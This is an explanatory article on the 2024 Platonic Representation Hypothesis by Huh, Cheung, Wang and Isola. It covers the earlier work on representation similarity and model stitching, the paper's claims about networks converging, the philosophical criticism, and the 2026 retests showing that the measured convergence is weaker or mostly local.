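# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis: the central claim of the 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola

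## Before 2024: how networks represent data, and the first signs that they agree

The platonic representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks increasingly encode the world in the same way as they grow larger and more capable, even when they are trained for different purposes and on different data, including different kinds of data such as images and text. According to the hypothesis, they are approaching a statistical model of the reality behind the data. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed it in 2024 in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They drew on about ten years of work in which researchers had compared the insides of networks, and sometimes cut networks up and joined the pieces.

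### Layers, vectors and kernels

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights, applies a simple fixed function and passes a new list to the next layer. In an image network, the first list holds the colours of the pixels, and the last might hold a score for each category the picture could belong to. The weights start out random. Training gradually adjusts them so that the network does better at its *objective*, the task it is trained to do, such as naming the object in a photograph, predicting the next word of a sentence or filling in a blanked-out patch of a picture. The examples used in training are called the training data, and their type (images, text, sound or video) is their *modality*.

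Researchers usually study a network one layer at a time. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is the network's *representation*, or embedding, of that input. The list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands in all. Similar inputs tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. In a language model, for example, the vector for "dog" lies fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

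Two networks can't be compared by feeding both the same picture and checking whether the numbers match, because the numbers can differ even when the networks agree. If two neurons in a layer are swapped, along with the weights that read from them, the network gives the same answers but its vectors change. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe a more general version of the problem, in which multiplying a layer's output by any invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, leaves the result unchanged. Since training starts from random weights, nothing makes two runs settle on the same order or the same axes. The layers may not even have the same number of neurons.

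What does survive a reordering or a rotation is the pattern of similarities *among* the inputs. Here is a made-up case, with three animals and two tiny networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for dog | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Vector for cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Vector for jellyfish | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Similarity of dog and cat | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of dog and jellyfish | 0 | 0 |
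| Similarity of cat and jellyfish | 0.28 | 0 |

The similarity between two vectors is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For dog and cat in network A, that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A vector of two numbers can't be matched entry by entry with a vector of three, but the similarities in the bottom rows are easy to compare. In both networks, the dog is close to the cat and unrelated to the jellyfish. The networks differ modestly in how similar the cat is to the jellyfish.

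The full table of such similarities, for every pair of inputs, is the representation's *kernel*. In symbols, K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where f(x) is the vector for input x and the angle brackets mean the multiply-and-add step. In this literature, *alignment* means how similar two networks' kernels are, not whether an AI system has the right goals. Comparing kernels works even between an image network and a text network, if each picture has a matching piece of text. Neuroscientists had used tables of this kind for years to compare individuals and species, where a neuron in one brain has no obvious counterpart in another.

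A matrix that stretches the space changes the kernel, even though the network can compensate for it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good measure should be sensitive to stretching, because the directions along which a layer's activity varies most are much the same across training runs.

### Comparing and joining vision networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) reported the earliest of the findings that Huh and colleagues built on, and their method used no kernels. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, they joined the front of one image network to the back of another, a technique now known as *model stitching*. The back came from AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the picture. AlexNet had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The front came from another network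 trained on ImageNet or from one trained on a different collection, MIT Places. Lenc and Vedaldi put one new layer of linear filters between the two parts and trained only that layer.

Without the new layer, the hybrid got more than 99% of the pictures wrong. With it, joining the networks after the first layer gave an error of 43%, the same as the intact AlexNet. Joining them at later layers raised the error. After the fifth layer, it was 50% with the front of the other ImageNet network and 65% with the front of the Places network. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers hold a generic code for images, while the later ones specialise in their task. So networks trained on different photographs did have something in common, but mostly at the stage of simple visual features. Huh and colleagues connect the result to the edge-like filters found in both artificial networks and biological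 vision.

Researchers still disagreed in 2019 about whether the deeper layers of different networks are alike. Earlier studies had reported little similarity between the middle layers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Kornblith and colleagues at Google showed that much of the problem came from the measures of similarity. They trained ten copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested how often each measure matched a layer in one copy to the same layer in another. Measures from the older canonical-correlation family were right at most 15% of the time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole kernels, was right 99.3% of the time. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures.

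When they then made the networks wider by adding channels to each layer, the CKA between separately trained copies rose towards 1, sooner in the early layers than in the late ones. Huh and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that alignment grows with scale, but small image networks trained on tiny photographs are narrow evidence for a claim about AI in general. Two other results in the same paper weaken the case for convergence. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, had similar early layers but not similar late ones. And in the layer just before the output, the part of the space that two CIFAR-10 networks shared had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories in the dataset, so much of their similarity at that depth may have come from the labels.

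Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) returned to stitching in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* and described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every good network works in its own way, and no other network can use its internal representations. In the "*Anna Karenina*" scenario, named after the novel's opening line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

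They measured the *stitching penalty*. They replaced a network A's layers up to layer ℓ with the early layers r of another network, then trained the best simple layer s they could find to connect the two parts. The penalty is the loss of the stitched network minus the loss of A, or L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A). If good networks are snowflakes, each with its own way of representing data, the penalty should be large.

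The added error was mostly small. Networks of the same design with different random starts could be joined at every layer with at most about 3% extra error. More surprisingly, so could networks trained with quite different objectives. Bansal and colleagues took image networks trained without any labels (*self-supervised* training) and joined them to a network of the same design trained with labels, both on ImageNet, which added up to 5% error. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the added error never exceeded 3%, while CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. The two methods can give such different results because CKA counts every number in the vector. Adding a thousand random entries to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer learns to ignore them.

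Unlike a similarity score, stitching also has a direction. Replacing the front of a network trained on 10,000 pictures with the front of one trained on 25,000 improved its performance. Bansal and colleagues point out that theory did not guarantee this, because the better network could have developed features that the weaker one could not use.

The connecting layer might itself account for a low penalty, so Bansal and colleagues tried stitching in an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at the deeper layers. A later paper, *Model Stitching* (2023), reports that a given layer can be joined successfully to many layers of the other network, where its researchers had expected only one or two near neighbours to fit. A low penalty therefore shows that the back half can use what the front half supplies, but not that the two layers hold the same thing. Bansal and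 colleagues also note that all their results are from vision.

### From one language to another, and from images to text

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, removed the need for the trained connecting layer. They chose a set of reference inputs, called *anchors*, and replaced each vector with a list of its similarities to those anchors. In effect, each input is now represented by a row of the kernel. If two networks' vectors differ only by a rotation or a change of scale, these lists are identical.

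The researchers first tried this on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which had learned from different data. Across about 20,000 words, the raw vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, which is effectively none. When the researchers instead represented each word by its similarities to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86. The two models agreed less on each word's ten nearest neighbours, with an overlap between 0.34 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

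Next they took four language models, one each for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. They trained a classifier on the English model to tell good Amazon reviews from bad, then used the same classifier with the other three. With raw vectors the scores ranged from 44 to 54 out of 100, about what guessing would give. With anchors, which here were English reviews and their translations, Spanish reached 83, French 78 and Japanese 66, compared with 90 for English. Someone has to supply the translated anchors, so the method doesn't discover the correspondence between languages on its own.

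In a side experiment that bears directly on the later hypothesis, they trained about 2,000 networks on Cora, a standard graph dataset, and compared each with a single well-performing reference network. The more accurate networks tended to have representations closer to the reference. Over the course of training, the correlation between accuracy and closeness averaged 0.955, excluding networks that never exceeded 0.5 accuracy.

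The text models in this study were trained on different languages, not on different modalities as Huh and colleagues later wrote. Moschella and colleagues also tested image and graph networks, but paired each only with networks of the same type. In separate work, the same group used anchors to combine an image model and a text model into a joint model without training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists this work under the title *ASIF*. Materials scientists have since used anchor atoms to map seven models of atomic behaviour into one shared space, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*.

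Only the last of the five studies linked two modalities. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image networks to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. They froze both networks and trained a single linear map on captioning, which turned the image network's output into vectors that GPT-J could process as if they were words. If the two kinds of network represent the world very differently, a linear map should not be enough for this task.

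The study is useful because it compares three image networks whose training involved different amounts of language. CLIP was trained on images paired with full captions. NF-ResNet was trained to sort images into named categories, which provides a limited form of language. BEIT was trained only to fill in hidden patches of images, without any text. On a standard captioning score, CLIP reached 43.9, NF-ResNet 28.5 and BEIT 18.9. Image networks with random weights scored about 5, so the linear map couldn't have been producing the captions by itself.

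BEIT is the important test of whether vision and language converge *independently*, because it was trained without language, and its results are mixed. Given photographs of animals, GPT-J named the right animal 13% of the time with BEIT, against 59% with CLIP. But when it named the wrong animal with BEIT, that animal was on average about as closely related to the right one as in its mistakes with CLIP. BEIT's input conveyed coarse properties, such as having flippers or living in water, rather than the category itself. On questions about pictures, after four worked examples, GPT-J scored 31.7% with BEIT's input, below the 37.0% it scored with no picture. Huh and colleagues summarise the study as showing good performance on both captioning and question answering, which is fair for CLIP but too generous for BEIT.

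### The MIT meetings of 2023

The MIT project started from a different puzzle. In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, larger networks with more training data were clearly doing better at many tasks at once, but it was not clear why. "Everyone in AI research was going through an existential life crisis," Huh told Quanta Magazine. Huh, then a graduate student in Isola's lab, began meeting regularly with Isola, Cheung and Wang to discuss how scaling might be changing networks' internal representations.

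If stronger networks trained on the same data have more similar representations, they may just be learning the quirks of that dataset better, rather than getting closer to an accurate picture of the world. The ten shared dimensions in the CIFAR-10 networks illustrate this. If networks trained on *different* data also become more similar, features of the world behind both datasets are a better explanation than quirks. Similarity between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text would be stronger evidence still, since pixels and words have so little in common on the surface.

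The argument depends on the two networks having learned independently. CLIP had learned from captions, so its close fit with GPT-J is less convincing evidence than BEIT's, even though BEIT's fit was the weakest. As of 2022, nobody had checked across many models whether the fit between independently trained networks improved as the models did. About a year after their first conversations, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola decided to write a paper reviewing the evidence for convergence and arguing for an explanation of it.

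## May to July 2024: what the paper claims and why it invokes Plato

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola posted their paper as a preprint in May 2024. The hypothesis stands in a box on the first page: whatever task a neural network learns, and from whatever kind of data, such networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" in the way they represent their inputs. Huh and colleagues pack several claims into that sentence, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the next:

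- Neural networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data.
- The likeness crosses modalities, so that a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text come to agree.
- Scale drives the process, together with the variety of data and tasks.
- The process has an end point, which Huh and colleagues call the *platonic representation*.
- This end point is a model of the world, or more exactly of the joint distribution over the events that produce the data.

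A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of events. Forks appear near plates far more often than near tyres, both in photographs and in stories. A network that has learned many such regularities has a statistical model of the world, even if nothing in it encodes why people put forks beside plates.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why scale should have this effect. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task narrows the choice. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which should keep a big network from settling on a needlessly complicated one. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that these reasons explain why the similarity would grow, but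 not why there is any shared structure to begin with.

The last item on the list separates the hypothesis from the older "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all good networks are alike. If every good image network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, the networks would be alike, but only because they relied on the same misleading cue. Huh and colleagues claim both that good networks are alike and that what they share reflects the statistics of the world.

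### The cave

In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only shadows on a wall and know nothing of the objects that cast them. Huh and colleagues compare training data to the shadows and the world to the objects. A photograph of a street and a sentence describing it are then two shadows of the same event. Vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world," Isola told Quanta Magazine.

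Huh and colleagues borrow loosely from Plato. Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality* explains that, for Plato, ordinary objects are only shadows of the Forms, such as the ideal table that gives every table its "tableness". Huh and colleagues instead treat the ordinary world as the reality behind the shadows.

They add in a footnote that an "event" can be a mere index, like a catalogue number shared by a picture and its caption, rather than a physical happening. They suggest that this may be closer to what Plato meant, because scholars (they cite Nettleship, 1897) have argued that the allegory rejects any notion of a true state of the world. The platonic reality would then be the joint distribution itself, meaning the pattern of which indices occur together.

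So the paper contains two ideas of reality, a physical world in front of a camera and a pattern of co-occurrence. The mathematical argument requires only the pattern, but the comparison with *convergent realism*, a position in the philosophy of science, depends on the physical world. Convergent realists such as Hilary Putnam held that science gets closer to the truth through observation, and Huh and colleagues write on their project page that deep networks work similarly. In MIT EECS's *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, Isola has since described what lies behind language, images and sound as "some kind of causal reality". That is a stronger claim than the one in the box, because how often forks and plates appear together doesn't by itself show what causes what.

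### Can similarity show what a representation is about?

In July 2026, Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* applied a problem from the philosophy of mind to the hypothesis. Suppose some brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog. The fact that dogs cause the state isn't enough to show that it represents dogs, because the light reflected off the dog and the image on the retina also cause it, and a horse might too on a dark evening. The correlation doesn't determine whether the state means "dog" and misrepresents the horse, or means "dog or badly lit horse" and represents it correctly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

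Comparing kernels doesn't show whether networks have misrepresented something. If two image networks both place a murky photograph of a horse among the dogs, their kernels agree whether both are mistaken about the animal or both have correctly registered a doglike shape. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment is compatible with a much weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

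Function might settle the matter. According to *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking for the rest of the system. In the classic versions these functions come from evolution, which would rule out neural networks, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows them to come from learning and feedback too. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the later parts of a network use a given activation, and comparing networks on particular tasks instead of in the abstract.

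They also describe a more modest reading that avoids the objection, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, without specifying what that structure is. Landau and Keren think the appeal to convergent realism makes it hard to limit the hypothesis to this claim. But the hypothesis would lose little without that appeal. Its experiments compare patterns of similarity and its mathematics concerns patterns of co-occurrence, and neither requires an account of what a single vector represents.

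Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure but deny that it is the *fundamental* structure of reality. Dragons don't exist, yet the vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and the same holds for images of dragons. Room-temperature water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in warm water, so "hot" and "cold" may partly describe the perceiver.

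They add Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before, say, 2050, or else blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need an equally clumsy definition of "green", even though "green" looks like the more basic word. So agreement on a set of categories doesn't prove that nature is divided the same way.

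"Fundamental" is largely Ramidi and Scharp's word for the claim. Huh and colleagues mostly write of an "underlying" reality, which could be as ordinary as a street. Dragons are still a problem for them, because a sentence about a dragon is not an observation of one. Their footnote offers a possible answer, which is that dragon stories and dragon paintings do exist and share a pattern of co-occurrence. Ramidi and Scharp's explanation is similar. They hold that people use words together when the things those words stand for go together in experience, so the shared geometry reflects the world as humans experience it. Networks can still converge on that, but it is a narrower target than reality.

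### One-to-one observation and the reach of the claim

The claim is narrower than its wording suggests. Huh and colleagues consider only vector representations, and their evidence comes mainly from vision and language. Their argument holds only for systems that must do well at many tasks, and only when the modalities carry the same information.

In their mathematical argument, they make this last condition exact by assuming that observation is *one-to-one*, or bijective. This means that each event has exactly one image or text and each image or text belongs to exactly one event, so no information is lost. If a photograph and its caption were both one-to-one observations of the same event, the caption would in principle be enough to reconstruct the photograph.

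Real captions leave out much of what pictures show. The word "apple", for example, doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong, partly for this reason. He told Quanta that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in their main test contain very similar information by design, but that people still go to art museums when they could read the catalogue.

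Huh and colleagues accept that the hypothesis needs a more nuanced version and sketch one. If the inputs are rich enough and the networks large enough, the representations converge fully. Otherwise, the poorer representation aligns with the richer one only up to a cap, which depends on each network's capacity and on the *mutual information* between the inputs, meaning how much one input reveals about the other. In a preliminary test with captions of different lengths, more detailed captions gave better alignment, which is consistent with this version. The researchers add that the cap may not matter much in practice, since CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks even though its training favours only what images and captions share.

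The weaker version is more plausible but harder to test. Unless someone estimates the cap for a given set of pictures and captions, a low score could mean either that the networks represent the same things differently or that the captions left too much out.

Some exceptions to the hypothesis have causes other than lost information. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, which Huh and colleagues attribute partly to slow and expensive hardware that limits the amount and variety of training data. Special-purpose systems may never converge. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and for either of them a shortcut detached from reality could be more efficient.

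Huh et al. also suggest that networks might be growing alike because the people who build them share goals and equipment. Researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and the designs that succeed are the ones that suit the available computer chips. This possibility threatens the paper's explanation of the trend more than the trend itself, and more measurements of similarity between the usual networks can't rule it out.

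### What would follow if it were true

Huh and colleagues draw several consequences, each with a condition attached:

| Consequence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scale is enough for convergence, whatever the method | The method must still capture how events occur together, and some methods need far more data and computing power than others |
| Images help to train language models, and text helps to train vision models | A representation common to both modalities exists |
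| Larger models hallucinate less, that is, produce fewer false statements | The training data are a "sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements" of the world |
| Larger models exaggerate the biases in their data less | The biases themselves remain, and the model reflects them more accurately |

The entries on hallucination and bias are in some tension. A model that reproduces the slant of its data more and more accurately is converging on the data, which means converging on reality only if the data are a fair sample of it. Huh and colleagues concede that the condition on hallucination may never be met.

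They also expect translation between modalities to become easy, though not automatic. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues infer from their hypothesis that the person could not do so at once, but would quickly learn to match sights to shapes known by touch. They cite a 2011 study of children born blind, who learned to do this soon after gaining sight. Similarly, a language model would need some training before it could handle images.

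Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, including Isola, applied the idea about sharing data in *Better Together* (2025). They passed images and text through one shared network without matching pictures to captions. When they retrained the whole image model, it averaged 84.0% accuracy on nine sets of photographs, compared with 81.5% for a network that had seen only images. With the image model frozen and one labelled picture per category, the averages were 51.4% and 45.5%. Text on unrelated subjects brought no gain, so the benefit came from the meaning of the text and not just from having more data.

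In these tests, though, the researchers generated the text from templates about the categories in the photographs and set the classifier's starting point from the average text vector for each category. Labels therefore connected the text to the photographs even without captions. In separate tests that used no labels to train the shared network, the gains were smaller, between about 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points on eight datasets.

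The 2024 paper also predicted a conversion rate between words and pixels. On a set of pet photographs, Gupta and colleagues found that one image was worth about 1,034 words when the image and text models were trained separately, and about 228 with CLIP, whose image and text models were trained together. They tested only image and sound classification, not whether images help with language tasks in the same way. The results show that related text contains information an image classifier can use. The hypothesis would lead us to expect this, but it could happen even if the two kinds of network were not converging.

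### Publication and reception

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the work as a position paper, in a separate track introduced in 2024. The track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, asked for a clearly stated position, support from reasoning and evidence, and the potential to start a useful discussion. Reviewers did not have to agree with the position, and Wagstaff directed new research that took no position to the main track. Acceptance therefore meant that reviewers found the hypothesis well argued and worth debating, but not necessarily proved. The project page's summary ends, "We hope this work sparks vigorous debate." Huh, Cheung and colleagues' *Position* (2024) carries the label in its proceedings title, but most later writers omit it.

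The paper opened a session of talks at ICML in Vienna on 23 July 2024 (ICML, *Oral 2A Representation Learning 1*). ICML selected only 144 of 9,653 submissions for talks, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*. Later that year, Isola gave an invited lecture with the same title at UniReps (2024), a workshop on how different networks develop similar representations.

Early press reports varied in their caution. The Decoder's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* described the claim and its limits, including the lack of a standard representation in robotics. Discover Magazine ended with the "shocking implication" that humans and computers will one day perceive the world in essentially the same way. Huh and colleagues report growing similarity between networks and brains, but they do not make that prediction. Later evidence on vision goes against it. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic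 Representations in visual cortex*, notes that image networks account for only about half of the variation in neural activity in high-level visual cortex, and that this figure has barely changed in ten years.

The boldest reading so far is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, November 2026), which argues that AI companies are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of the same system, and that progress will probably level off once the world runs out of new concepts. Trask relies on *Plato's Key*, in which Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved internal states between 12 language models. All 12 were trained on language, so the test can't show that networks agree across modalities, let alone that they have learned nearly everything there is to learn.

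Isola told Quanta in January 2026 that half the community says the hypothesis is obvious and the other half finds it "obviously wrong". He added that he and his three co-authors "were happy with that response."

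## Measuring the convergence, from the 2024 figures to the retests of 2026

How similar two networks appear depends partly on the measure used. In their experiments, Huh and colleagues used the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*, which ignores most of the kernel and compares only the few inputs that each network places closest to a given input.

Suppose that item 1 is a picture with its caption. An image network places the pictures of items 2, 3 and 5 nearest to it, and a language model places the captions of items 3, 5 and 9 nearest. The two lists share two items out of three, so item 1 scores 2/3. The order within each list makes no difference, and neither do the distances. The score for the two networks is the average over all items:

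score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the length of each list, and |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| is the number of neighbours of item i that appear on both lists. Identical lists give a score of 1. Two unrelated networks would still score about k/(n − 1) by chance.

Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA, which works on the whole kernel. One subtracts averages from each network's table of similarities, which gives K̄ and L̄, then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, written ⟨K̄, L̄⟩. A final division keeps the result between 0 and 1:

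CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / √(⟨K̄, K̄⟩ ⟨L̄, L̄⟩)

About a thousand items form some 500,000 pairs, and most of these pair things that have little to do with each other. CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, even between networks of the same modality. Huh and colleagues argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much. When they varied the number of neighbours in a related score, the trend was clearest for short lists and became less conclusive as the lists grew. Their choice to focus on near neighbours is defensible, and they disclosed it. But they made it after CKA had given a weaker result, so it matters whether the trend also appears with other measures.

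### The tests of 2024

The first test compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes. Huh and colleagues ran every model on 19 standard classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved. Models in the stronger groups resembled each other closely, while those in the weaker groups varied more.

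Sixty of the 78 models were ResNets, a fairly old design. Each was trained on its own image dataset, and many of those datasets were synthetic. If these networks make up the weaker groups, as seems likely, some of the variety among weak models comes from differences in their training data.

The main test compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10. Huh and colleagues fed the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. They averaged the vectors of all the words in each caption, because the vector of the last word alone gave no strong signal. They didn't know at which depth the two models' representations might match, so they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

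The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. CLIP, which had learned from captions, scored highest, and its score dropped after further training on ImageNet labels.

The top score was about 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, sixteen times the roughly 0.1 expected by chance. They still disagreed on more than eight of the ten. Huh and colleagues ask whether this disagreement is noise or a sign of major differences, and leave the question open.

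They also checked whether language models that align better with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or text, do better on other tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, performance rose linearly with alignment. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the pattern was more like "emergence", in which an ability appears rather suddenly. Stronger language models tend to be stronger at everything, so neither result shows that alignment itself helps.

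In a preliminary test of caption length, Huh and colleagues took pictures with very detailed descriptions and had a language model, Llama 3 8B, shorten the descriptions to various lengths. More detailed captions gave better alignment.

### Efros and Isola on what to look for

All the cross-modal evidence in these tests came from a small number of pictures. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago, who has studied similarity between language models, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset may not carry over to a "weirder" one. Efros, who raised the objection about art museums and their catalogues, would rather study where models differ.

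In the same article, though not in direct reply, Isola said he finds the cases where models converge more compelling than the cases where they may not. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he said, and he thinks that listing disagreements explains less. This is a good reason to look for common structure, but measuring how much of a network's representation is common requires counting the disagreements as well.

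### Shuffling the captions

In February 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) pointed out two ways larger networks can score higher without being more alike.

One is width, the number of entries in a vector. Random vectors with very many entries are almost all at right angles to each other. Each input then resembles only itself, and any two networks with that property have nearly the same kernel. For unrelated representations of width d, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the 2024 setting. The neighbour score is largely unaffected because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

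Taking the best pair of layers also tends to raise the scores of deeper networks, because they have more layers to choose from. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 possible pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores will usually beat the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They randomly reassigned the captions to pictures many times, each time repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then took the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. Raw scores at or below τ become 0, and a higher score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so a perfect score remains 1.

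They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The uncorrected 0.86 is compatible with the "very weak" trend that Huh and colleagues reported, because a small rise can be steady. For Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of vectors after fitting one onto the other as closely as possible, the correlation went from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

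Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears but local convergence survives. A correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence, but it is a much weaker basis for a general law. They also found that different networks placed the same items near each other, but at different distances. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction.

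They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. This is logically correct, because two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. But the evidence now supports this weaker claim rather than the original, which concerned whole kernels and not just which points are near each other.

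### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

In April, Efros and three colleagues returned to the subject in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). They argue that 1,024 items are too few for nearest neighbours to be very meaningful. In a pool that small, the picture nearest to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and the caption nearest to the photograph's own caption may belong to that same vehicle only because there is nothing closer. With millions more items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so both find better matches but no longer agree.

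They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as starting points but enlarged the pool in which DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model OpenLLaMA could find neighbours. At 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours had fallen from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. Both scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million in a pool this large. Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so scores above chance show only partial agreement.

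A neighbour score could fall in a bigger pool for any pair of networks, so the comparison within one modality is the important control. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of items, however large the pool. Two DINOv2 models agreed for 35% to 45%. These scores no more than halved as the pool grew, while agreement between image and text fell about fiftyfold over the same range. Koepke and colleagues also tried better captions, having Google's Gemini 3 Flash describe a million of the pictures in almost 500 words each. The image-text scores were higher at every pool size but still fell as the pool grew.

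The agreement held up when Koepke and colleagues let the lists grow with the pool, setting k to one hundredth of n. At 15 million items, each list then has 150,000 entries, enough for a broad category such as vehicles. The original test used lists of 10 from a pool of 1,024, also about one hundredth, so Huh and colleagues had measured agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues add that the same was true of Gröger and colleagues, whose "local" neighbourhoods were the same size. In a pool of a million, the link with capability also vanished for lists of 10 and came back for lists of 10,000.

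The score of 0.16 is low partly because the measure was strict. But the measure was also lenient in that it never tested fine distinctions, so even a score near 1 at that scale would not have shown agreement on them.

### Whether newer models continue the trend

Huh and colleagues predicted in 2024 that alignment would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones, on the original Wikipedia items. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to predict alignment from the old models' scores, then applied the same line to the new models. The figures below are R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means worse than that.

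| Benchmark | What it tests | Old models | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in basic training. On the other four, newer models that outperform the best older models align with vision no better than before. The extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or a reasoning model doesn't fully explain this, because the old trend line also failed on all six benchmarks for newer models without that training.

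A negative R² doesn't by itself prove that alignment has stopped rising, because the old line would also fit badly if alignment were rising more slowly. The better evidence for a plateau is that curves fitted freely to all 55 models, using two whole-kernel measures, flatten among the recent ones. Koepke and colleagues varied only the language models, comparing them with four sizes of DINOv2, so they left open what happens when vision models improve at the same time, which is the case the hypothesis is about.

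### How far longer captions help

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the limit that incomplete captions place on alignment matters in practice. They used ImageNet photographs with Gemini captions ranging from one sentence to more than a thousand words. Alignment rose as the captions got longer, then stalled somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

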